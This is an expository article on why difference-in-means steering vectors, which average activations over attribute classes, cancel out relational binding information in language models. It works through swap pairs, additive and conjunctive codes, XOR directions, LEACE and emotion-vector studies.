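# Why class-conditional mean differences average away relational binding information in neural activations

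## Binding and class averages: what the two terms mean

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, often by averaging them. To find how a language model represents France, a researcher runs the model on texts that mention France and on texts that mention another country, averages the model's internal numbers over each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with France. Texts also link the things they mention, for example by saying that one person lives in France and another lives somewhere else. Psychologists and computer scientists call this link *binding*. A method that finds the direction for France does not necessarily show who lives there.

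### Tokens, activations and linear probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a second step transforms each vector on its own. In models that write text from left to right, a token can take in information only from earlier tokens. An *activation* is the vector at one token position and one layer. A model with 60 layers that reads a ten-token sentence produces 600 activations.

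Attention lets the activation at the word "France" take in information from earlier words. After a few layers, this activation may therefore differ between "Alice lives in France" and "Bob lives in France."

Researchers often assume that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where each v is a unit vector representing a feature and each a is the amount of that feature present. If few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of x with a feature's direction is roughly the amount of that feature, so finding a concept means finding its direction.

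One way to look for the direction is to train a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of one activation's coordinates. For an activation z, the probe computes w·z + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant, and predicts "France" if the result is above zero. Training fits the weights to labelled examples, for instance by minimising binary cross-entropy, as in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). This penalty is large when the classifier gives a wrong label high probability.

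### Difference-in-means, step by step

The other way needs no training. The researcher first labels a set of inputs by whether they have the property of interest, then runs the model on each and records the activation at a chosen layer and token position. Averaging the recorded activations within each group gives two *class-conditional means*, μ₊ for the inputs with the property and μ₋ for those without. The last step is to subtract:

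d = μ₊ − μ₋

This vector d is the *difference-in-means*. If the two groups are two values of one attribute, say France and Thailand, d is an *attribute contrast*. When there are no matched counterexamples, a common shortcut is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset instead of the mean of a negative group, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

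The method is popular because it has no training loop to tune and needs only one run of the model per text plus some arithmetic. Small samples are often enough. *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, for example, builds its vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative samples. Researchers can also add the resulting vector d back into the model while it is running, which is called activation steering. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes this as x + αd, where α sets how strongly d is applied. If d is the direction of some concept, the model's output should shift towards that concept. Researchers usually compute a candidate d at many layers and positions and keep the one that steers best or one that does well on some numerical criterion.

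A trained probe can separate classes that the difference in means does not. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and three texts about Thailand gave (−10, −10), (0, 0) and (10, 10), while three about France gave (−9, −10), (1, 0) and (11, 10). The means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so their difference d is (1, 0). Projecting onto d keeps only the first coordinate, where the classes interleave, with Thailand at −10, 0 and 10 and France at −9, 1 and 11. Yet the first coordinate minus the second is 0 for every Thailand text and 1 for every France text, and a probe could learn this rule. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the general case, in which two classes overlap considerably along the line between their means although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. So a weak result from class means does not show that the information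 is missing, even for a plain attribute.

The more familiar worry is that d contains too much, because two groups of prompts rarely differ in only one respect. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the things that tend to differ along with the intended concept, and any of these can end up in the vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) likewise notes that such vectors, though simple and effective, mix several concepts in a single direction. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the difference approximately isolates the target when everything else in the activations has a similar mean in both groups. Experimenters therefore try to balance everything else, but this creates a problem for binding, which needs an example to explain.

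### Alice, Bob and the swap

The standard example comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who gave models short passages about people and the countries in whose capitals they live. Trimmed a little, one of them reads:

> Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.

Alice and Bob are the *entities*, the things described. France and Thailand are the *attributes*, the values ascribed to them. *Binding* is the relation that ties a given attribute to a given entity in this context and not to another, and an *assignment* is one complete way of pairing the entities with the attributes. Two people and two countries, each country used once, allow two assignments. Four of each would allow 24. The other assignment in the small case is:

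> Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France.

Two contexts like these, with the same entities and attributes but opposite assignments, form a *swap pair*. Reordering the sentences does not change the assignment, so "Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in France." has the same assignment as the first text. In the swap pair above, however, France is assigned to a different person and also moves from the first sentence to the second, so an experiment that compares only those two texts cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

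Both members of a swap pair mention Alice and France, and in both, Alice lives somewhere and France is somebody's home. The answers differ only when a question asks whether a particular person and a particular country belong together. Binding is thus a fact about a pair of tokens, and information about "Alice" alone or "France" alone can't determine it.

This point is about the relation and leaves open how a network stores it. "France" comes after "Alice" in the first text, so attention could write something about Alice into the activation at "France", and that single activation would then carry the answer. Or the network could put matching marks on the two tokens, which is roughly what Feng and Steinhardt's interventions suggest it does. Such a mark has meaning only when compared with the mark on another token. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that ordinary linear probing may find no useful signal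 in such marks, and that detecting relations may require looking at two tokens together.

A model can learn in training that Paris is the capital of France and keep that fact in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed from one text to the next. But where Alice lives holds only within the passage, and the next passage may contradict it, so Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding must occur in the activations. In their tests on passages with two people, LLaMA 30-b, an open language model from Meta, reached an accuracy of 0.99 on questions about the first person and 1.00 on questions about the second, after calibration to correct for its general preference for some answers over others. A model this accurate has stored who lives where, so an analysis of its activations that doesn't find this information has missed it.

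### Where the binding problem comes from

Psychologists first met the binding problem in human vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register features such as colour and shape early and in parallel, but need focused attention to put the features of each object together. In one experiment, six subjects searched cards for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate consistent with a scan of about 60 milliseconds per item. When the target was instead any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target. The theory also predicts that without attention people will sometimes combine real features wrongly. Treisman had already found many such errors in a task where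 the shapes and colours of two items changed places between one display and the next, which is effectively a swap pair. *Perceptual Grouping and Attention in Visual Search for Features and for Objects* (Treisman, 1982) recounts a result even closer to the problem with averages. An area of red Os and blue Xs beside an area of red Xs and blue Os does not separate by itself into two regions, although an area of red letters beside an area of blue ones does. In the first case, a tally of colours and shapes would be the same for both areas. These findings are not evidence about artificial networks, but they show clearly that a system can have all the features available and still combine them wrongly.

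In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used the argument against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. In its simplest form, the problem is that a sum has no order. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck and a capybara. If their feature vectors are added, a duck on a capybara has the same representation as a capybara on a duck. An obvious fix is to mark roles, with one vector for "duck on top" and another for "capybara underneath". Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* showed why this is not enough. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The same problem arises with Alice and Bob. Both are residents and both countries are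 residences, so the roles do not determine who lives in which country.

A network can record which items go together by giving each combination its own feature, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this takes too many features. A hundred names and a hundred countries need 200 features if each name and country has its own, and 10,000 if each pairing does. For whole sentences, the number becomes absurdly large. They concluded that a network can have combinatorial structure only by implementing a symbolic system. That conclusion has drawn many replies, but their example of the two beliefs does not depend on it.

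Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) brought the two histories together in their survey *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trace a simple form of the problem in networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. If a network has separate features for colour and shape, and it sees a red apple and a green pear, the combined pattern could equally stand for a green apple and a red pear. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe. Greff and his co-authors believed that existing networks fail to bind flexibly, and that this is the main reason they generalise worse than people. That claim is too strong to apply without qualification to today's language models, given how well LLaMA did on Alice and Bob. But the ambiguity they describe still applies to any summary that records only which features are present.

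An attribute contrast may be such a summary. Suppose a researcher builds one for France against Thailand from the two texts of the swap pair, recording the activation at each country's name. Each text contributes one activation to the France group and one to the Thailand group. France is Alice's home in the first text and Bob's in the second, so each group contains both assignments in equal number. This is good design by the standard in *One Token Can Be Enough*, because the residents' names are balanced and cannot leak into the direction for the country. But any information in the activations about who lives where also enters both averages, where it may cancel. Whether all of it cancels depends on how the network stores the assignment and how evenly the data mix the pairings. The question for both theory and experiment is therefore how much information about the assignment remains after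 averaging over attribute classes.

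## Theory: why averages over attribute classes lose the assignment

When the data are balanced, the part of each activation that records the assignment cancels out of an attribute contrast completely. A few lines of algebra show why. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the activation at "France" is a sum of two vectors, one for the country and one that marks which entity–attribute pair the country belongs to. With a term for everything else, the activation at a country's name is

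Z = f(a) + b(k) + noise

Here a is the attribute value, France or Thailand, and f(a) is its vector. The *pair index* k is 0 for the first pair in the text and 1 for the second. The *binding vector* b(k) is the part of the activation that marks k. The noise covers variation such as wording and sentence length, and its average is the same for both countries. The activation at each person's name also has a mark for that person's k, and the model finds Alice's country by retrieving the one marked with the same k as her name. On this account, "France" as the home of the first person differs from "France" as the home of the second only by Δ = b(1) − b(0).

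### Averaging the marks

Every activation in the France class contains the same f(France). The marks average to b(0) + P(k=1 | France) Δ, where P(k=1 | France) is the share of France tokens that belong to the second pair. The Thailand mean has the same form, and subtracting it removes b(0) and the average noise:

d = f(France) − f(Thailand) + [P(k=1 | France) − P(k=1 | Thailand)] Δ

If France and Thailand come second equally often, the bracket is zero, and d is simply the difference between the two countries' vectors.

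For example, in a two-coordinate case without noise, let f(France) = (2, 0) and f(Thailand) = (−2, 0), and let the marks be b(0) = (0, −1) and b(1) = (0, 1). Then Δ = (0, 2).

| Text | Activation at "France" | Activation at "Thailand" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France. | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Class mean | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

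The contrast is d = (4, 0). Only the second coordinate changes between the two texts, and it is 0 in both means. Yet if that coordinate is −1 for "Alice" and 1 for "Bob", matching its values gives the right resident every time.

Even when the bracket is zero, d may not be perpendicular to Δ. Suppose the marks were (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1) instead. The class means and d would stay the same, but the first coordinate at "France" would be 1.5 in the first pair and 2.5 in the second. Projections of single activations onto d would therefore vary with the order, although the order contributed nothing to d.

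### Entities and combinations in one activation

A network could also copy information about the person into the activation at the country's name. Wattenberg and Viégas sketch a layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁, where A is a fixed matrix. If attention carries Alice's vector along to "France" in a similar way, the activation there becomes Z = f(a) + g(e) + noise, where g(e) is the contribution of the resident e. A linear probe trained to separate Alice's countries from Bob's could then read the resident from this activation alone. The attribute contrast between values a and a′ is

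d = f(a) − f(a′) + Σₑ [P(e | a) − P(e | a′)] g(e)

When each person lives in each country equally often, every bracket is zero and the resident terms drop out of d. Otherwise, d includes the association between residents and countries in the dataset. If Alice is the resident in 80% of the France texts and 20% of the Thailand texts, d contains 0.6[g(Alice) − g(Bob)]. That term is the same for every text, including those where Alice lives in Thailand.

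Both formulas so far describe an *additive code*, which sums a separate vector for each factor, called its *main effect*. A *conjunctive code* also has an *interaction term* h(e, a), which depends jointly on the person and the country, so that Alice-in-France has a direction of its own. Part of this term can survive averaging. Suppose one coordinate of h is 5 for Alice in France, 1 for Bob in France, 0 for Alice in Thailand and 2 for Bob in Thailand. The France average is 3 and the Thailand average is 1, so the contrast gains 2 in this coordinate. This gain is the same whoever lives in each country. The part that depends on the resident is the remainder around each country's average, which is +2 for Alice and −2 for Bob in France, and −1 for Alice and +1 for Bob in Thailand. These remainders always average to zero within a country. An attribute contrast can therefore differ from f(a) − f(a′)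 and still contain no information about who lives where.

Wattenberg and Viégas review an old proposal for such a term, the outer product, which multiplies every coordinate of the person's vector by every coordinate of the country's vector. Because the product is linear in each vector, averaging it over people gives the outer product of the average person vector and the country's vector. If the people's vectors average to zero, the averaged term vanishes. The studies that Wattenberg and Viégas cite reached mixed conclusions about whether trained networks use this code.

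Interaction terms can nevertheless be large in real models. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", followed by a query about one person. Varying both colours independently gives four versions of each text. Shu split the output of an attention step at a token in the query into a main effect A for one person's colour, a main effect B for the other's, and an interaction I. In a middle layer, the interaction made up 49% of the three terms' summed squared lengths in GPT-2, 82% in Qwen and 65% in Llama. Its share stayed below 10% for sentences that tested subject–number agreement.

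In Shu's formulas, changing Lina's colour moves the vector by 2(A + I) when Niko has one colour and by 2(A − I) when he has the other. These two movements pointed in nearly opposite directions in Qwen's middle layer, with a cosine of −0.82. A contrast between all texts with a red Lina and all texts with a blue Lina would average them to 2A and lose I. However, the term I depends on whether the two colours are the same or different, and they are different in both members of a swap pair, so it is not the assignment. Shu's measurements therefore show how much an average can remove from a real model, but not that the model stores assignments in an interaction term.

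The cancellation does not depend on any of these formulas. If every text in a dataset comes with its swap partner, exchanging each text for its partner leaves the dataset with the same texts, so the class means and d do not change. Any part of d that indicated who lives where would change under this exchange, so d has no such part.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the missing quantity. It describes a scene by a feature code F, which lists the features present, and an object code O, which lists the combinations present. It measures binding beyond features as I(O; Z | F), the information that a representation Z gives about O when F is already known. The paper studies images, but the definition also fits Alice and Bob. Both members of a swap pair have the same F, and O can take two values, so Z can give at most one bit about O if the two are equally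 likely. For 24 equally likely assignments of four people to four countries, the maximum would be about 4.6 bits. Sorting activations by country uses only labels from F.

### When the data favour one order

Balance is easy to lose. A script that listed the countries alphabetically would put France before Thailand in every text. Suppose, less drastically, that France comes first in 80% of the texts and Thailand in 20%. Then France is second in 20% and Thailand in 80%, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.8, and

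d = f(France) − f(Thailand) − 0.6Δ

In the two-coordinate example, the France mean moves to (2, −0.6) and the Thailand mean to (−2, 0.6). The contrast becomes (4, −1.2), about 17 degrees from the balanced contrast.

The Δ term in d is an artefact of sentence order, not a sign of binding, even though Δ is the vector that marks pairs. If Alice and Bob come first equally often, independently of the countries, Alice still lives in France in exactly half the texts, and the classes do not differ in their residents. The extra term depends on whether the country is in the first or second sentence. In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." the activation at "France" is (2, −1), and its dot product with d is 9.2. With the sentences reversed, the activation is (2, 1) and the dot product falls to 6.8, although Alice still lives in France.

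The artefact could also mislead someone who steers with d. Adding −5/3 times d to an activation is meant to push it away from France and towards Thailand, but the order term also contributes exactly +Δ, the full difference between the mark of the first pair and the mark of the second. If the model's answers about who lives where then changed, the uneven data might be the cause, and the experiment would provide little evidence about how the model represents France.

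As long as both orders occur in the data, the researcher can set the bracket to zero, whatever their proportions. To do this, the researcher averages the France tokens separately for first and second place, gives the two averages equal weight, and does the same for Thailand.

### Where the information goes

Balanced averaging doesn't change the individual activations, so the marks remain as spread within each class. Half the France tokens have the mark b(0) and half have b(1), each |Δ|/2 from their midpoint, so the marks add a variance of |Δ|²/4 along Δ. In the table, this spread appears in the second coordinate, which takes the values −1 and 1 and has variance 1.

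The Thailand class has the same spread, so comparing the variances of the two classes would not reveal the marks either. Someone would have to look within one class, where the activations form two clusters if the noise is small enough. But the clusters would give only the pair index, and finding the resident would still require the mark at a person's name. A linear probe trained to tell France from Thailand does not help, because the marks are irrelevant variation for that task. If Δ is not perpendicular to the difference between the countries, training tends to produce weights that cancel Δ.

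When the data are uneven, some of the spread becomes a shift of the means. If a share p of a class comes second, the variance along Δ is p(1 − p)|Δ|², which is 0.25|Δ|² for an even split and 0.16|Δ|² for p = 0.2. The difference, 0.09|Δ|², is the square of 0.3|Δ|, which is how far the class mean moves from the midpoint.

Random order leaves some imbalance in a finite sample. Suppose each class has n texts and the two orders are equally likely in each text. The share of tokens in second place then has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) in each class, and the difference between two independent shares has a standard deviation of 1/√(2n). The contrast therefore contains a chance residue of typical length |Δ|/√(2n). This is 0.05|Δ| for n = 200 and 0.1|Δ| for n = 50, the number of positive samples in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*.

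The residue is larger when both classes come from the same n texts. Thailand must be first whenever France is second, so the two errors always add, and the typical residue is |Δ|/√n, or about 0.07|Δ| for n = 200. Including both members of every swap pair removes the residue entirely.

How much a residue of 0.05|Δ| matters depends on the length of Δ. If the two marks lie ten times as far apart as the vectors for the two countries, the residue is half as long as the attribute difference the researcher wants to isolate. The researcher can distinguish the two kinds of contamination by drawing a new sample, because a chance residue changes in size and sign from sample to sample, while an order artefact like −0.6Δ recurs in every sample.

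### Marks that change from text to text

So far every text has used the same two marks, b(0) and b(1), and the attribute contrast still lost them. Wattenberg and Viégas warn about linear probing for a different reason, which is that the marks may differ from one text to the next.

Wattenberg and Viégas compare binding vectors to the identifiers that link records in a database. In their formulation, two tokens with vectors t₁ and t₂ belong together if A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂, where A_id is a matrix. The identifiers only need to match within a text, so their values could be effectively random, as long as different pairs in the same text get identifiers that are far apart. The identifiers for two pairs might be −1 and 1 in one text, 4 and −3 in the next, and 0 and 6 in a third. A linear probe would then have no fixed direction to learn. Dictionary learning, which searches a large set of activations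 for recurring directions, might miss the identifiers for the same reason. Wattenberg and Viégas call features that standard methods miss in this way "dark matter". They describe their arguments as conjectural, and they did not test this one on a trained model.

If a model's marks vary randomly between texts, even sorting the tokens by pair index would not help, because the difference between second and first marks would average to zero over many texts. In the cancellation derived above, the marks are consistent and Δ vanishes only because the researcher sorted the tokens by country. A probe trained on the label "first or second pair" could still find it. Feng and Steinhardt's interventions suggest that the marks are consistent in the models they studied. An attribute contrast looks the same in either case, so its failure to show binding is not evidence that the marks are random.

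### Whose emotion an emotion vector tracks

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used class averaging to look for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, April 2026). They had the model write stories about a character who feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion (12 on each of 100 topics). They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged over that emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed directions that explained half the variance in the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts.

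*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) repeats the procedure for 23 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Each of its class means covers all 125 stories for an emotion, regardless of who the characters are.

In the terms of the Alice and Bob example, the emotion is the attribute and the character is the entity. Since the same topics recur for every emotion and the characters vary, most information in the activations about particular characters should cancel, including any interaction between character and emotion that averages to zero. The cancellation is probably not exact. The model may have written certain kinds of character more often for certain emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues think some dataset confounds likely remain.

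These averages identify emotions well, but that is not evidence about binding. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies the story protocol to static word vectors, which cannot record which character feels what because each word has the same vector in every sentence. Averages of these vectors still reproduced the evidence that emotions can be decoded, even for new topics and when the stories were not allowed to name the emotion. Anthropic had not released its stories, so the paper tested only the protocol, and Claude's own vectors may well contain more information than static ones.

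Sofroniew and colleagues' findings about whose emotion the vectors track fit the derivation. At a given token, the vectors track the emotion relevant to the present text and to what comes next. By themselves, they do not persistently track the state of any particular entity, including the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation. In one test, where the user's message expressed an emotion that a good reply would not share, the vectors' activations at the end of the message correlated only weakly with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, adds that the vectors temporarily follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story, and may return to Claude's own at the end.

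This does not establish that the model lacks a lasting record of each character's emotion, because averaging over many characters would produce vectors that aren't tied to any one of them even if such a record existed. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also searched for a record with a trained classifier. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker's emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or irrelevant to the topic, and trained the classifier to identify that emotion from 15 options. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the activations were weak. The researchers suspected that it had overfitted to quirks of the training dialogues. They concluded that a lasting, character-specific state, if there is one, is probably nonlinear or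 implicit in the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens. Averaging over characters does not affect this evidence, but it is a negative result from only one kind of classifier.

Another of their experiments shows the effects of binding despite the averaging. They wrote 16 passages in which two people have different emotions, followed by a sentence that refers to both people again. When a later word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" vector's activation at that word was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The "calm" vector contains nothing about the friend, but the model had to use the pairing of person and emotion to retrieve the right emotion. Once retrieved, that emotion was an ordinary attribute that the averaged vector could detect.

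The researchers also computed averages that accounted for whose emotion it was. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing an emotion for each separately, and computed vectors for each one's emotion during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other party's emotion. For the same emotion, vectors from these two groups were nearly perpendicular. The pattern held when generic names replaced "Human" and "Assistant", so these vectors distinguish the current speaker from the other party without being tied to either character. Sofroniew and colleagues could not rule out Assistant-specific representations that their methods did not identify.

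## Theory: when XOR-like structure can appear as a mean shift

Sorting activations by country removes the assignment from the averages. A researcher could instead sort them by the assignment, and the result would then depend on how the activations encode it. For the activation at a country's name, let x be +1 if the country is France and −1 if it is Thailand, and let y be +1 if the resident is Alice and −1 if it is Bob. The product xy is +1 for Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, which occur together in one text of the swap pair. It is −1 for the two combinations in the other text, so xy labels the assignment. Computer scientists call such a label an XOR ("exclusive or"). It depends only on whether the two factors agree or differ, so neither factor alone gives any information about it.

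### Four combinations and three contrasts

Leaving out noise, the activation is

Z = m + xu + yv + xyw

Here m is the overall mean, u and v are the main effects of country and resident, and w is the interaction term. The formula holds for any network, because m, u, v and w can be chosen to match any four average activations, one for each combination of country and resident. The code is additive if w is zero and conjunctive otherwise.

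| Combination | x | y | xy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | m + u + v + w |
| Bob in France | +1 | −1 | −1 | m + u − v − w |
| Alice in Thailand | −1 | +1 | −1 | m − u + v − w |
| Bob in Thailand | −1 | −1 | +1 | m − u − v + w |

If the four combinations are equally common, the France rows average to m + u and the Thailand rows to m − u, so the contrast on x, which is their difference, is 2u. Likewise, the contrast on y is 2v, and the contrast on xy, the XOR label, is 2w. A balanced attribute contrast therefore never contains the interaction term, however large w is. The XOR contrast contains only that term, so it is zero for an additive code but not for a conjunctive one.

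The coordinate used earlier has values 5 for Alice in France, 1 for Bob in France, 0 for Alice in Thailand and 2 for Bob in Thailand. Its attribute contrast was 2. Its XOR contrast is the average of 5 and 2 minus the average of 1 and 0, which is 3.

The XOR contrast has to pool the tokens of both countries. Among the France tokens alone, the assignment label coincides with the resident label, and the contrast is 2(v + w), which can be large even if w is zero.

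With uneven data, the interaction can enter an attribute contrast. If ȳ₊ is the average of y where x is +1 and ȳ₋ is its average where x is −1, the contrast by x is

d = 2u + (ȳ₊ − ȳ₋)v + (ȳ₊ + ȳ₋)w

For complete texts about two people and two countries, w drops out of the contrast. Each text with Alice in France also has Bob in Thailand, so ȳ₋ is always −ȳ₊ and the last bracket is zero. Other datasets do not guarantee this. If y is +1 in every example, the contrast by x is 2(u + w), and the two vectors cannot be separated using the data.

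### What equal means rule out

A trained probe sometimes finds a direction that a difference-in-means misses, but Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on this in *LEACE*. The class-conditional means are equal if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any convex loss. A constant predictor gives the same output for every input. A loss is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are, if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses.

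If the class means are equal and the loss is convex in the predictor's output, then for every linear predictor there is a constant one that does at least as well. A linear predictor's output at a class mean is the average of its outputs over that class, so by convexity, replacing each activation with its class mean does not raise the expected loss. When the class means are equal, this replacement makes every activation the same vector, and the predictor's output becomes constant.

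The other half of the proof shows that, if the class means differ, small weights can improve on the best constant predictor under cross-entropy. When the two classes make up shares p and 1 − p of the data, the loss at that predictor falls fastest as the weights move along p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋). This is the direction of the difference-in-means d, so a logistic probe that starts from the best constant takes its first training step along d.

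When w is zero, both XOR class means equal m, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do no better than a constant. When w is not zero, some linear probe does better, though perhaps not by much. Suppose u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (0.2, 0.2). The XOR contrast is (0.4, 0.4), but the segment joining the two points of one class crosses the segment joining the two points of the other, so no line separates the classes. A line or plane can separate them perfectly if w points at least partly out of the plane of u and v, or if w lies in that plane but is long enough, as with w = (2, 0).

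The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy counts all errors equally, whatever their size, and does not correspond to a convex loss. In the same example with w = 0 and m = 0, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to the first class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the second. Both class means are (0, 0), yet the rule "first class if the coordinates add up to more than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly, an accuracy of 75%. The misclassified point, (−1, −1), is three times as far from the line as each of the others. If the probe's score is the sum of the coordinates minus 1, the average cross-entropy is 0.997, which is worse than the 0.693 from a constant guess of one half. No line classifies all four points correctly, so a claim to have found a direction for an XOR needs accuracy above 75%.

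In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution that equal means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They also prove that equal means over a whole dataset can conflict with equal means inside its subgroups. Suppose x is a sensitive attribute to be hidden and y is a diagnosis that must stay readable. Within the two diagnosis groups, the contrasts by x are 2(u + w) and 2(u − w). If both are zero, then u and w are zero, and the overall contrast reduces to (ȳ₊ − ȳ₋)v. When x and y are associated, ȳ₊ − ȳ₋ is not zero, so the overall contrast can vanish only if v is also zero, in which case the means no longer differ by diagnosis.

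He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. They applied LEACE, Belrose and colleagues' method for making class means equal with the smallest possible change. Chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Activations whose class means are equal under one grouping of the data can therefore have different means under another.

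### XOR directions in language models

If networks used only additive codes, an XOR would never appear as a mean shift. The safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a language model with linear directions for two features may also have one for their XOR. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to show that models have no reason to represent arbitrary XORs, but conceded Shah's point after running the experiment.

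He took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop in layer 14 and trained linear probes on them. One label was the XOR of two unrelated facts about the text, whether it began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination. The probes' accuracy on held-out data was perfect or nearly perfect in every case he tried, including other features and other positions for the names.

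In the four-term formula, with x for the name and y for the negation, accuracy near 100% almost certainly means that w is not zero. If w were zero, the two XOR classes would have equal means, and a linear probe could reach that accuracy only if a few extreme activations balanced all the others. In a second test, Marks centered the affirmative and negated statements separately by subtracting each group's mean. This removes m and v and leaves xu + xyw. As expected, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR.

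The dataset had only about 2,400 training examples for 5,120 coordinates. A linear probe can usually fit any labels under those conditions, so only the held-out results count. In the comments on the post, readers noticed that some control probes scored well under 50%, and Marks agreed that his training and test sets were not independent. That flaw probably doesn't explain the XOR result, because a statement and its negation share a city and a name and therefore have opposite XOR labels, so a probe that memorised cities would tend to get the held-out partner wrong.

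Attempts at replication gave less consistent results. One reader tried the XOR of the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. The probes exceeded 90% on each feature but reached at most 75% on the XOR, no better than the line through the four points above. The reader had low confidence in these results. In another exchange, about the very small language model Pythia-70m, accuracy on the XOR passed 75% only in the last layer, at step 16,000 of training. It is therefore doubtful that models represent *every* XOR linearly, but one solid case is enough to show that an XOR can appear as a mean shift.

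Chance alone does not seem to produce w. Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, which preserves their overall statistics but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still read the name and the negation, but their accuracy on the XOR no longer beat 75%. One reader suggested that w arises because the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on the other. For example, an attention head that carries information about both features may carry less about each when both are present. In Shu's terms this is an interaction, because changing x has a different effect when y is +1 than when y is −1, whether or not the model uses the difference. Marks did not test whether the model uses it, because his experiments read activations without changing them.

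What worried Marks most was the effect on ordinary probes. Suppose a researcher computes a contrast by x on data where y is always +1. The result is 2(u + w). On new data where y is always −1, the two classes differ by 2(u − w), and the gap between them along the learned direction is proportional to

(u + w)·(u − w) = |u|² − |w|²

If the interaction is as long as the main effect, the gap is zero and the direction is useless on the new data. If it is longer, the classes swap sides. If it is a third as long, the gap is eight-ninths of what it would be without the interaction. Probes often work on new kinds of data, so interactions are probably shorter than main effects in many cases. Marks's plots are consistent with this, since the negation varied along the direction of greatest variance in his activations and the name along the third, while the XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

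*Compressed Computation* (2025) calculates the weights needed to recover a plain feature and an XOR from the same four groups of neurons in a toy network. It reports that the weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for the plain feature. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use the plain feature. This may partly explain why probes generalise in spite of w, although the calculation concerns one small circuit, not a language model.

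### Truth and negation

Negation also provides a well-measured example of cancellation. Researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and found that a probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a formula of the same form as the one above. They collected statements on six topics, such as city locations and chemical symbols, and negated each by inserting "not". They then approximated the activation at the end of each statement as

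a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the main effect of truth and t_P is the interaction of truth with negation. There is no separate term for negation because each topic has two means μ, one for its affirmative statements and one for its negated ones.

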